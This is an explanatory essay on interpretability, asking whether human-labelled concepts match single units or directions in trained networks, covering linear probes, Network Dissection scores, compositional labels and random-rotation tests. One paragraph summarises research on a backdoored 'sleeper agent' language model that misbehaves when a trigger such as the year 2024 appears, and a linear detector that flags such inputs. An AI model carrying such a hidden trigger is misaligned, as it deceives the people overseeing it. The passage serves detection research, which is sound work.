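# Do human-labelled concepts correspond to individual units or directions in trained neural networks?

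## What is claimed when a unit or direction is named after a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "bicycle", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the strengths of the connections between the layers, and nobody decides in advance what each part of a layer will respond to. Interpretability researchers study trained networks to find out. They often label parts of a layer with human words, saying for example that one part detects wheels and another stripes, and then use those words to explain the network's outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this practice to a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, who described trained networks whose neurons encoded interpretable features.

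### Units, layers and directions

A layer consists of units. For a given input, each unit outputs a number called its activation, and the activations of all the layer's units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a unit is one channel of a layer. It applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so its output is a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 units, and later networks have layers with thousands.

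Suppose that one unit outputs 1 when a picture contains a wheel and 0 otherwise, and that a second unit does the same for faces. A direction is a weighted combination of the units, with the weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The value of an activation vector h = (h₁, h₂) along a direction d = (d₁, d₂) is d·h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂. The wheel unit is itself a direction, (1, 0), and the direction halfway between the two axes is (0.71, 0.71).

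| Picture | Wheel unit | Face unit | Halfway direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Portrait | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The halfway direction measures the total amount of wheel and face in the picture. It gives the bicycle and the portrait the same value, so it cannot distinguish wheels from faces. However, a cut-off at 1 picks out only the cyclist, which neither unit can do alone. Someone with a folder of cyclist photographs would report a "cyclist direction", and on these four pictures they would be right. A direction that fits a human word is therefore easier to find than it sounds, and finding one does not show that training organised the layer around that word.

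Units might be better places to look for concepts than the directions between them. Many layers apply a function to each unit separately, such as the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This treats the unit axes differently from all other directions, so the units form what Barez and colleagues, following earlier work, call a privileged basis. Elsewhere, such as in the residual stream (the running sum of layer outputs inside a language model), no operation singles out the axes, and a concept could just as well lie along any other direction. A privileged basis makes it more likely, but not certain, that units match concepts, and those concepts may not be ones that people have words for.

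### Concepts as sets of examples

To check a label, researchers first define the concept with annotated examples that they can compute with. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) uses images that are mostly labelled pixel by pixel for objects, parts, materials and colours. One pixel can carry several labels, so a point on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) needs much less annotation. It defines "striped" by contrasting photographs of striped things with random photographs, and some of its concepts are defined with 30 pictures from a search engine.

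A concept defined by examples includes whatever the examples have in common, intended or not. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Timo Freiesleben (2023) describes a collection of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A direction fitted to those pictures to represent "basketball" may represent "orange" instead, and no one could detect the mistake from the pictures alone.

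Whether a unit or direction appears to match a concept also depends on how people define the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Classifiers that read the network's activations to tell black stones from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy on the same network rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

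### Linear probes

The classifiers in the Othello experiment were linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a layer's activations to predict whether a concept is present. It computes a score

s = w·h + b,

where h is the activation vector, w a list of learned weights and b a learned offset, and it predicts "present" when s is positive. Scaled to length one, w is a direction, so a probe also turns a set of examples into a candidate direction for the concept. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers: one can place them at many points in a network, and they take readings without altering it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection, their probes for those categories had an error rate of 94% after the first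 block of layers and 31% after the last.

A layer far from the input can be a better source for the category than one close to it, because later layers hold the category in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Still, no layer can add information about the picture that the pixels lacked. Alain and Bengio state formally that if Y depends only on X, and Z only on Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does.

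This is also why probes are usually linear. A powerful enough classifier could find wheels in the raw pixels, and its success would be due to the classifier's own computation. As Barez and colleagues put it, a complex probe may show only that a property can be computed from the activations, not that the layer encodes it in any meaningful sense.

Even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also placed probes in a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers whose weights were random.

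### Where the expectation comes from

The hope that a trained network will have a part for each concept rests on a view about data. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012), a review of how networks learn their own encodings, assumes that data arise from several underlying factors, and that most of what one learns about one factor holds across many settings of the others. An image, for example, results from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces. These factors interact, as when shadows fall across each other and create false outlines. A good representation would separate, or "disentangle", the factors while discarding as little information as is practical. The review also assumes that categories such as kinds of object tend to form separate clusters in the data, and suggests that people have names for them because of that structure.

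The review argues for distributed representations, in which each concept involves several active units and each unit takes part in many concepts. A factor therefore does not need its own unit. Distributed representations can distinguish more cases with the same number of units. Ten on-off units can distinguish ten cases if exactly one is on at a time, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if they can combine freely.

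The move from layers to units came later and gradually. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) described a disentangled representation as one from which a simple transformation, such as a linear one, can predict the factors, "ideally" using only a few elements of the representation. Zhou and colleagues narrowed this to single units with human-named meanings, and counted a representation as disentangled if its units have meanings such as a face, a wheel or the colour green. Kim and colleagues kept the human concepts but dropped the requirement that each match a single unit. They described an interpretation as a function, which they took to be linear, from a vector space of the network's internal values to a vector space of human concepts.

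These were reasonable things to try, but each adds something that the original assumption did not contain. Bengio and colleagues left open how to train a network to disentangle anything. A classifier's training rewards correct answers at the last layer, and Alain and Bengio note that any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product. A network may also rely on regularities that people have no word for, and Barez and colleagues define a concept in a way that allows for this. And if a layer encodes more features than it has units, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the features cannot each have their own unit.

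### Readable, specially aligned, used

"This is the wheel unit" can therefore mean several things, and much of the disagreement in this literature seems to come from using evidence for a weak reading to support a strong one.

The weakest claim is that the concept is *readable* from the layer, meaning that some linear probe predicts it well on held-out examples. This claim is about the whole layer and does not pick out any unit.

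A stronger claim is that this particular unit or direction is *specially aligned* with the concept, meaning that it matches the concept better than other units, random directions in the same layer, or units and directions in an untrained network. The claim is meaningful only if such alternatives are specified. Zhou and colleagues tested two hypotheses by rotating the axes at random. The first is that interpretability is a generic property of the layer's typical directions, so units are no more meaningful than any other direction. The second is that training converges on a special basis in which units line up with explanatory factors.

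The strongest claim is that the network uses the unit or direction to compute its output. If so, changing the activation there should change the output as the concept would lead one to expect. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a "feature": a direction or other structure in a layer is a feature for a concept only if its activation both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. Freiesleben requires coactivation, where the part is active when the concept is present, and functional role, where removing or manipulating the part disturbs what the concept does for the prediction. His coactivation requirement is weaker than special alignment because it doesn't compare the part with other directions.

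A small change to the two-unit layer shows that some of these claims can hold without the others. Suppose unit A outputs 0.71 × (wheel + face) and unit B outputs 0.71 × (wheel − face). One can still recover wheel and face exactly from A and B. Suppose also that the next layer computes the network's output, "person present", as 0.71A − 0.71B.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Wheel probe (0.71A + 0.71B) | Output: person present |
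|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parked bicycle | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Portrait | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probe in the fourth column correctly classifies every picture by whether it contains a wheel, but neither unit alone separates pictures with wheels from those without. Unit A gives the same value to the bicycle and the portrait, and unit B gives the same value to the cyclist and the empty field. The network's output also doesn't depend on wheels. Adding a wheel to the empty field raises A and B by the same amount, so the two changes cancel and the output stays at 0.

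The original layer, with its clean wheel unit, could also fail the last test. If the next layer took its input from the face unit alone, the wheel unit would match its label perfectly but have no effect on the rest of the network. Conversely, a network with the mixed units could use information about wheels by computing 0.71A + 0.71B, even though no single unit could correctly be labelled "wheel".

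There seems to be a similar gap in large models between what can be read from the activations and what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for whether a statement is true in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they had instructed to answer falsely. They split the activations into the learned directions of a sparse autoencoder (a model that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions). They then ranked the directions by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to it. Only two directions appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing 16 directions that ranked high on both counts reversed the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random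 ones. The probe-only directions therefore had some effect, and when the researchers ranked the directions on one half of the statements and removed them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. In this test of one model on one task, how closely a direction lined up with a good probe was still a poor guide to how much it affected the answer.

### Why it matters to someone relying on the explanation

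Kim and colleagues applied their method to a network that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images. Suppose such a system tells a specialist that it graded a patient's eye as severe "because of bleeding". If bleeding can merely be read from some layer, the explanation describes the image but doesn't explain the grade. If the "bleeding" direction actually follows something that tends to accompany bleeding in the example images, such as a darker image, the explanation will mislead the specialist when a patient's image shows one without the other. And if the network does not use the direction, an engineer who adjusts it to correct the grading will not change the grades. *FaCT* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with built-in concept explanations, names health as a domain where explanations should not mislead users. It also reports that users could not interpret some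 of the concepts that its explanations traced faithfully.

The same confusion can lead an auditor to fault a sound classifier or approve a flawed one. Freiesleben mentions the well-known worry that a classifier may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Finding that "snow" can be read from the network does not show that the classifier relies on it, and finding a direction labelled "husky face" does not rule that out if the husky pictures used to assign the label were full of snow. Freiesleben is concerned that some methods already give end users explanations that assume units represent human concepts.

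Not every use needs the strongest claim, though. Barez and colleagues describe work on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in its input. A simple linear detector scored above 99% at separating triggered from untriggered inputs, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers who built it thought the two kinds of input produced activations so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector can flag triggered inputs even if its direction isn't special and the model doesn't use it, but it doesn't explain why the model misbehaves.

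## Measuring how well a single unit matches a labelled concept

Showing that a unit matches "wheel" better than its neighbours do requires a way to score the match. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed a score that later researchers have used, extended and criticised. They treat each unit of a convolutional network as if it outlined one kind of thing in photographs, and score how closely its outlines match annotated ones.

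### The procedure

Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections of annotated images into a dataset called Broden, for "broadly and densely labelled". It covers 1,197 concepts, each with a corresponding English word and at least ten sample images.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
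| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of the eleven colour names.

For each unit, the researcher then does the following.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
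2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images, and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit has its own T, so a unit that tends to output large numbers gains no advantage.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the annotated picture by interpolating between its values, because the grid is coarser than the picture.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid reaches T. The marked pixels are the unit's mask, M.
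5. Compare M with the labelled region L of every concept, using the intersection over union, summed over images:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

6. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, and call it a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

The sums in step 5 include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, because the original collections did not all annotate the same things. To summarise a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that have at least one detector in it. They call this the number of unique detectors, and twelve units that detect dogs add only one to it.

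Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 3,000, and the two regions share 400. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. The unit counts as a wheel detector, although 600 of its 1,000 marked pixels lie outside any wheel and it misses 2,600 of the 3,000 wheel pixels.

The scores reflect what a network has learned. When Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to a network trained to add colour to grey images, whose input contained no colour, they found almost no colour detectors. Comparing networks requires more care, because a layer with more units is more likely to include one that matches a given concept. Among the networks Zhou and colleagues compared, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, but VGG-16 had the most relative to its number of units.

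### What a score of 0.04 amounts to

Two familiar quantities make the IoU easier to read. Precision is the share of the unit's marked pixels that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's pixels that the unit marks. Dividing the IoU formula through by the overlap gives

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

When the mask and the concept cover equal areas, precision and recall are equal, and an IoU of 0.04 means both are 1/13, or about 7.7%. A unit can therefore count as a detector even though more than 92% of its mask lies outside the concept and the mask misses more than 92% of the concept. Among the best units, Zhou and colleagues report detectors for buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25, which means an overlap of more than 40% when the areas are equal.

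The fixed size of the mask also limits which concepts can pass. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels scored and a large concept covers a share f of them, the IoU is highest when the whole mask falls inside the concept. It is then 0.005/f, which exceeds 0.04 only if f is below 12.5%. A unit that responded only to sky would therefore fail if sky filled an eighth or more of those pixels. Colours come close to this limit because every pixel is assigned one of eleven colours, so each colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels also fails, even if the mask contains all of it. These limits vary somewhat between categories, because the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels across all of Broden and the scoring for each category uses only part of the dataset.

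Zhou and colleagues say that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This supports using the cut-off to compare networks, but gives little reason to rely on one unit's label. The six steps don't compare 0.04 with what an arbitrary mask would score, and taking the best of 1,197 attempts for each unit would raise an arbitrary mask's score too. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with randomly rotated axes provides such a comparison for a layer as a whole.

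### What human raters made of the labels

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with paid raters. For each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, a rater saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases were Network Dissection's labels, and others were descriptions that people had written for an earlier study, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which argued that networks trained only to recognise scenes develop object detectors. The raters did not know where each phrase came from.

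| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Automatic labels accepted | Human labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (first) | 57 of 96 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 (last) | 194 of 256 | 71% | 91% |

The percentages cover only the units in the second column, for which raters had already accepted a human description. At conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. At conv1, the same calculation gives about 21 of 96. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures match good descriptions for only a minority of those units.

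Zhou and colleagues report that, at conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the human labels for texture units. Some disagreements are about which word to use for a pattern. The procedure labelled one conv4 unit "chequered" where people had written "windows", and another "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Both words may be true of the 15 pictures that a rater sees.

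The more serious limitation is that raters saw only the unit's 15 strongest responses, so a "yes" means that the phrase fits those responses. Raters could not tell how many wheels fail to activate the unit, or what else activates it slightly less strongly.

### Labels outside the vocabulary

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that matches a recognisable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Such a unit may also be counted as a match for the wrong concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found an example in unit 106 of the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. Network Dissection labelled the unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but it responded to sports fields in general, for which the annotations had no single word.

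To fix this, they allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so they used beam search. They scored all the single concepts, kept the ten best, extended each of these by one more concept in every possible way, kept the ten best results, and repeated the process. For unit 106, this produced a formula of ten concepts that joined pitches, courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields and railings, and raised the IoU to 0.17. Across the layer's 512 units, the mean IoU of the best label rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten.

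Some of that rise was inevitable, because longer formulas can still include any single concept, so the best score cannot fall, and extra terms would also help to fit an arbitrary mask. Mu and Andreas's inspection of 128 units by hand is therefore more informative than the averages. They judged that 88 of the units responded to some meaningful combination and that the other 40 were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose terms were related, such as kinds of tower. Another ten had formulas that narrowed a concept, such as "water or river, but not blue". The remaining 28 had formulas that made sense only to someone looking at the pictures. For example, a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seemed to detect vertical rails, which Broden does not label. In such cases the formula gives a clue to the concept, but a person has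 to name it.

Mu and Andreas also applied the procedure to a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, using words and parts of speech as the concepts. Some of its units followed crude rules. One responded when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". The better a formula fitted a unit, the less accurate the model was on inputs that activated the unit (a correlation of −0.60, compared with +0.31 in the image network). A close fit to a human-readable rule can therefore be a sign that the network has learned a shortcut.

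Beam search can miss the best formula, because a good combination may start from concepts that score poorly alone. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often this happens. They separate pixels with exactly one label from pixels with several. For pixels with one label, they can calculate the effect of adding a concept to a formula by simple addition. For the others, they compute the smallest and largest possible overlap. These bounds let the search discard groups of formulas that cannot score highest, so it finds the best formula in about the time that beam search takes. When the concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas that beam search had produced were not the highest-scoring ones available.

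La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. They sort the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates textual labels, notes that both single-concept and compositional labels need images with outlined concepts, and that researchers apply them mainly to convolutional networks.

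The need for outlines is an obstacle for specialised networks. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network that identifies bird species, for which no suitable outlines existed. Using annotated everyday scenes instead produced labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. That is eight times the usual cut-off, although pool tables do not appear in the network's training images. The score correctly measured overlap on those scenes, but it did not show how the unit responds to birds.

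La Rosa and Gilpin instead outline concepts with a segmentation model that accepts free text, so the user can choose any list of concepts and any set of images. On a network trained to recognise places, labels from the model's outlines scored about as well as labels from human ones (0.079 against 0.070 for the highest range of activations, and 0.212 against 0.219 for the lowest). In a study with 100 participants, people rated the relevance of the bird network's new labels at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for labels based on everyday scenes.

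Although the scores were similar, the two sets of outlines led to the same labels only 56% of the time in the highest range of activations, which is where most claims about units come from. Many of the differences were harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others came from errors in the model's segmentation, in which upright tanks were often labelled as arcade machines. Users can also look at a unit's activations, add a concept that seems to be missing, and run the search again. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this is safe because the search drops any added concept that fits worse than the existing ones. This prevents additions from lowering the score, but the user has still chosen the vocabulary to suit the unit, so a fair test of the resulting label would need images that weren't used to choose it.

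### Units that fire on other things

A richer set of labels gives a unit a better name without making it a better detector. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined whether units can fairly be called "object detectors". They recorded the activations of more than 5,000 AlexNet units on 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

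The 2014 study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. By that standard, AlexNet's unit fc6.1199 is an excellent detector of Monarch butterflies, since 59 of its top 60 images show one. But those 59 are under 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold includes more Monarchs but also more images of other things. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, more than 99% of the images that activated the unit were not Monarchs.

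That last figure is a harsh measure because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. If a unit responded to every Monarch and to just 1% of the other photographs, 85% of its responses would still be wrong. The low recall among the top 60 images does not depend on rarity in this way, and it is enough to show that the images that activate the unit most are a poor guide to its behaviour. Counting images instead of pixels, the unit's IoU at the top-60 threshold is 59/(60 + 1,241 − 59), or 0.048. This would pass the usual cut-off despite the low recall, which shows how lenient that cut-off is.

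Gale and colleagues then tested units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. For the best of these units, 58 of the 100 most activating images were buses. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" had no buses among its top 100, and neither did seven others of the 25 bus units in that layer. The test is somewhat unfair to the labels because ImageNet gives each photograph one category, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" would count as a mistake. It also measures whole images, whereas Network Dissection measures outlines. Even so, a unit with 58 buses in its top 100, when 0.3% of the images are buses, clearly responds to something about them. It would be accurate to say that the unit responds to features common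 in buses, but calling it a "bus detector" would overstate how selective it is.

Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit responds to most images of the category and most of its responses are to that category. None of the hidden AlexNet units they examined came close to meeting it. Some of the same researchers had earlier found units that perfectly separated one letter or word from all others, but in much smaller recurrent networks that held several words in memory at once.

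### Concept Induction and the base rate

The butterfly unit has high precision but low recall when only its strongest responses are counted. Work on Concept Induction tends to find low precision with high recall. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) labelled the 64 neurons in a late layer of an InceptionV3 network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that left it at or below 20%. A reasoning program then searched a hierarchy of concepts drawn from Wikipedia for a description that covered the first group and excluded the second.

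To test a label, they used it as a search term and downloaded up to 100 images. They set some of these images aside and confirmed the label if at least 80% of that set activated the neuron. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons. On the remaining images, 29 of those 32 neurons also responded significantly more strongly to images for their own label than to images for other labels.

Neuron 0, labelled "snowy mountain", fired on 95% of the target images. The adjacent column, "Non-TLA" (non-target label activation), lists 52.57%. The text describes this as the share of the same images on which a different neuron fires, but that is probably a mistake. An earlier paper from the same group, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), defines it as the share of images outside the label that activate the labelled neuron. The medians that Sen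 Sarma and colleagues report fit the earlier definition if "activate" means any output above zero. The neuron's median output on non-target images is zero wherever the Non-TLA figure is below 50% and positive wherever it exceeds 50%, as it should be if more than half of those images activate the neuron.

On this reading, the snowy-mountain neuron fires on 95% of snowy mountains and on more than half of everything else. What a single firing tells an observer depends on how common snowy mountains are. Suppose that they appear in 1% of 10,000 photographs:

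| | Photographs | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy mountain | 100 | 95 |
| Anything else | 9,900 | about 5,204 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 5,299 |

Only 95 of the 5,299 firings, or 1.8%, are correct. If one photograph in ten showed a snowy mountain, 17% would be correct. The neuron labelled "dishwasher" has the best ratio of the 32, firing on 96% of its target images and 25% of others. Even so, if only 1% of images showed a dishwasher, fewer than 4% of its firings would be correct. The significance test does not measure how often a neuron's firings are correct. A neuron passes if its activations are typically higher for target images than for others, and one labelled "pole, handrail" passed while firing on 90% of target images and 69% of others.

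Counting any activation above zero as a firing is the least favourable way to use such a neuron. Its average output was 5.58 on snowy mountains and 1.22 on other images, so a higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms but miss some mountains. Dalal and colleagues tried higher thresholds, and also tried requiring several neurons to fire together. In their network, one "skyscraper" neuron fired on 99% of skyscrapers and 55% of other images. Requiring four neurons to fire together reduced these figures to 81% and 13%. This large improvement suggests that the layer spreads "skyscraper" over several units, as Dalal and colleagues expected. But if only 1% of images showed skyscrapers, fewer than 6% of the images on which all four neurons fired would show one.

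Dalal and colleagues recognised that high recall does not guarantee high precision, but they misinterpreted the false positive rate. Their "buffet" neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet. They conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections at that threshold are wrong. But 12.4% is the probability that the neuron fires when there is no buffet, whereas a user needs the probability that there is no buffet when the neuron fires. If 1% of images showed buffets and the neuron detected all of them, about 92% of its detections would be wrong.

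### Which scores notice a wrong label

The examples so far all go wrong because each check covers only one side of the match. The rater sees whether the 15 top patches show the concept, and the researcher sees how many target images activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that 19 published ways of evaluating labels all reduce to comparing two lists of numbers, one holding the unit's activation on each input and the other recording whether the concept is present. The methods differ in how they score the comparison, where the concept labels come from, which inputs they use, and whether they compare pixels, words or whole inputs.

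Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that fires on only the three pets. As in the rest of this section, we treat the unit as the detector when calculating precision and recall. They swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit fires.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
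| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Suppose a unit fires on every picture of a pet and on nothing else. Inspecting only the pictures that activate it measures precision, which is equally high for "pet" and "animal". Collecting pictures of a concept and checking whether the unit fires measures recall, which is equally high for "pet", "dog" and "cat". The IoU is highest for "pet" because it counts both activations outside the concept and pictures of the concept that fail to activate the unit.

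Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for any score, both using a unit with its correct label. The first test removes a random half of the concept's positive examples, and the second keeps them all and adds an equal number of false ones. To pass, a score had to drop noticeably for more than 90% of units in each test. Five of the 18 scores passed when the researchers ran the tests on image and language models. IoU dropped for 94% of units when labels were missing and for nearly 100% when there were extra ones. Precision, which a check of top images measures, did not drop for any unit when the researchers added false examples. Recall, which the Concept Induction studies use to confirm labels, dropped for only 46% of units when they removed half of the true examples. Most of the other failures came from rare concepts, for which a score such as plain accuracy depends almost entirely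 on inputs where the concept is absent and the unit is inactive.

These results favour Network Dissection's choice of score over the human check that Bau and colleagues used to validate it. Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, and the tests don't establish how high a score should be. If corrupting the labels lowers a unit's IoU from 0.05 to 0.03, the IoU passes, but the unit is still a poor detector. The IoU was also not the best of the five scores. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose correct label is known, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. The ordinary correlation between activation and concept reached 0.88 and the IoU 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They suspect the IoU did worse because its threshold reduces every activation to "on" or "off", and no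 single cut-off suits all units.

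## Comparing units with random directions in the same layer

Whether a unit's score is high depends on what other directions in the same layer would score. In early studies of units, researchers skipped this comparison. They described what the inputs that most activated a unit had in common, assuming that units were more likely than other directions to match concepts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found no difference between units and random directions. Bau and colleagues (2017) found a large difference. Both results can be correct because the two groups measured different things.

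### Top images, judged by eye

The usual way to inspect unit i is to find the images in a set with the highest h(x)·eᵢ, where h(x) is the activation vector for image x and eᵢ is the direction along unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked at the images with the highest h(x)·v. They did this for a network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits and for AlexNet, using images that the networks had not seen in training.

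The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the images for units. On MNIST, for example, one unit appeared to respond to a round stroke at the bottom of a digit, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the layer's whole space of activations, and questioned whether networks separate factors of variation across units.

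The evidence for this was slight. Szegedy and colleagues showed images for four MNIST units and four random directions, wrote the descriptions themselves after seeing the images, and did not score the result. Descriptions written this way will usually fit the images. Two of the rows, one from a unit and one from a random direction, consist almost entirely of 2s. The unit's row is captioned as having an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and the random direction's as having a lower left loop, but a 2 can have all three. Szegedy and colleagues also acknowledged that inspecting the images that most activate a unit or direction does not explain how a layer behaves on other inputs.

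A later experiment on text produced the same result with better controls. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated 25 coordinates of a language model and 33 random directions. They found one for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Random directions therefore do pick out related inputs, and the annotators were not just imagining patterns. The researchers attributed the results partly to the model placing similar sentences close together and partly to people's readiness to see patterns.

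### Rotating a whole layer

Bau and colleagues used their count of unique detectors instead of relying on a viewer's impression. They started with the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. To get random directions, they filled a 256 × 256 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and applied the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes its columns perpendicular and of length one. The result is a random rotation, Q, with every rotation equally likely.

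At every position in every image, they replaced the activation vector h with r = Qh. Each of the 256 numbers in r is the component of h along one random direction. They then scored these numbers as if each were the output of a unit.

Their two hypotheses predict different numbers of unique detectors in the rotated layer. If most directions in the layer match some concept, the number should stay about the same, although the detectors would be for different concepts. If training has lined up the units with concepts, the number should fall, and it fell by 80%.

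Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of separate turns in 128 perpendicular planes, and they applied a fraction α of each turn, from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The number of detectors fell as α increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on a larger collection of places and one on ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell more in the places network, which had more to begin with.

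After a full rotation, a layer has a fifth of its original number of unique detectors. If a layer had 50, we would expect 256 random directions in that layer to yield about ten. Some matches above the cut-off therefore require no special alignment, so the test is stronger evidence for a claim about the layer's total number of detectors than for any one unit's label.

### The rotated network computes the same thing

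Rotation discards no information, because multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ reverses it. Write the original network as g(f(x)), where f covers everything up to conv5 and g covers the rest. Zhou and colleagues define a new second half that takes the rotated activations r as its input:

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr)

For any image, the new network's output is g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), since QᵀQ leaves a vector unchanged. The two networks produce the same output for every input, yet one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. We therefore cannot tell from a network's accuracy whether its units match concepts.

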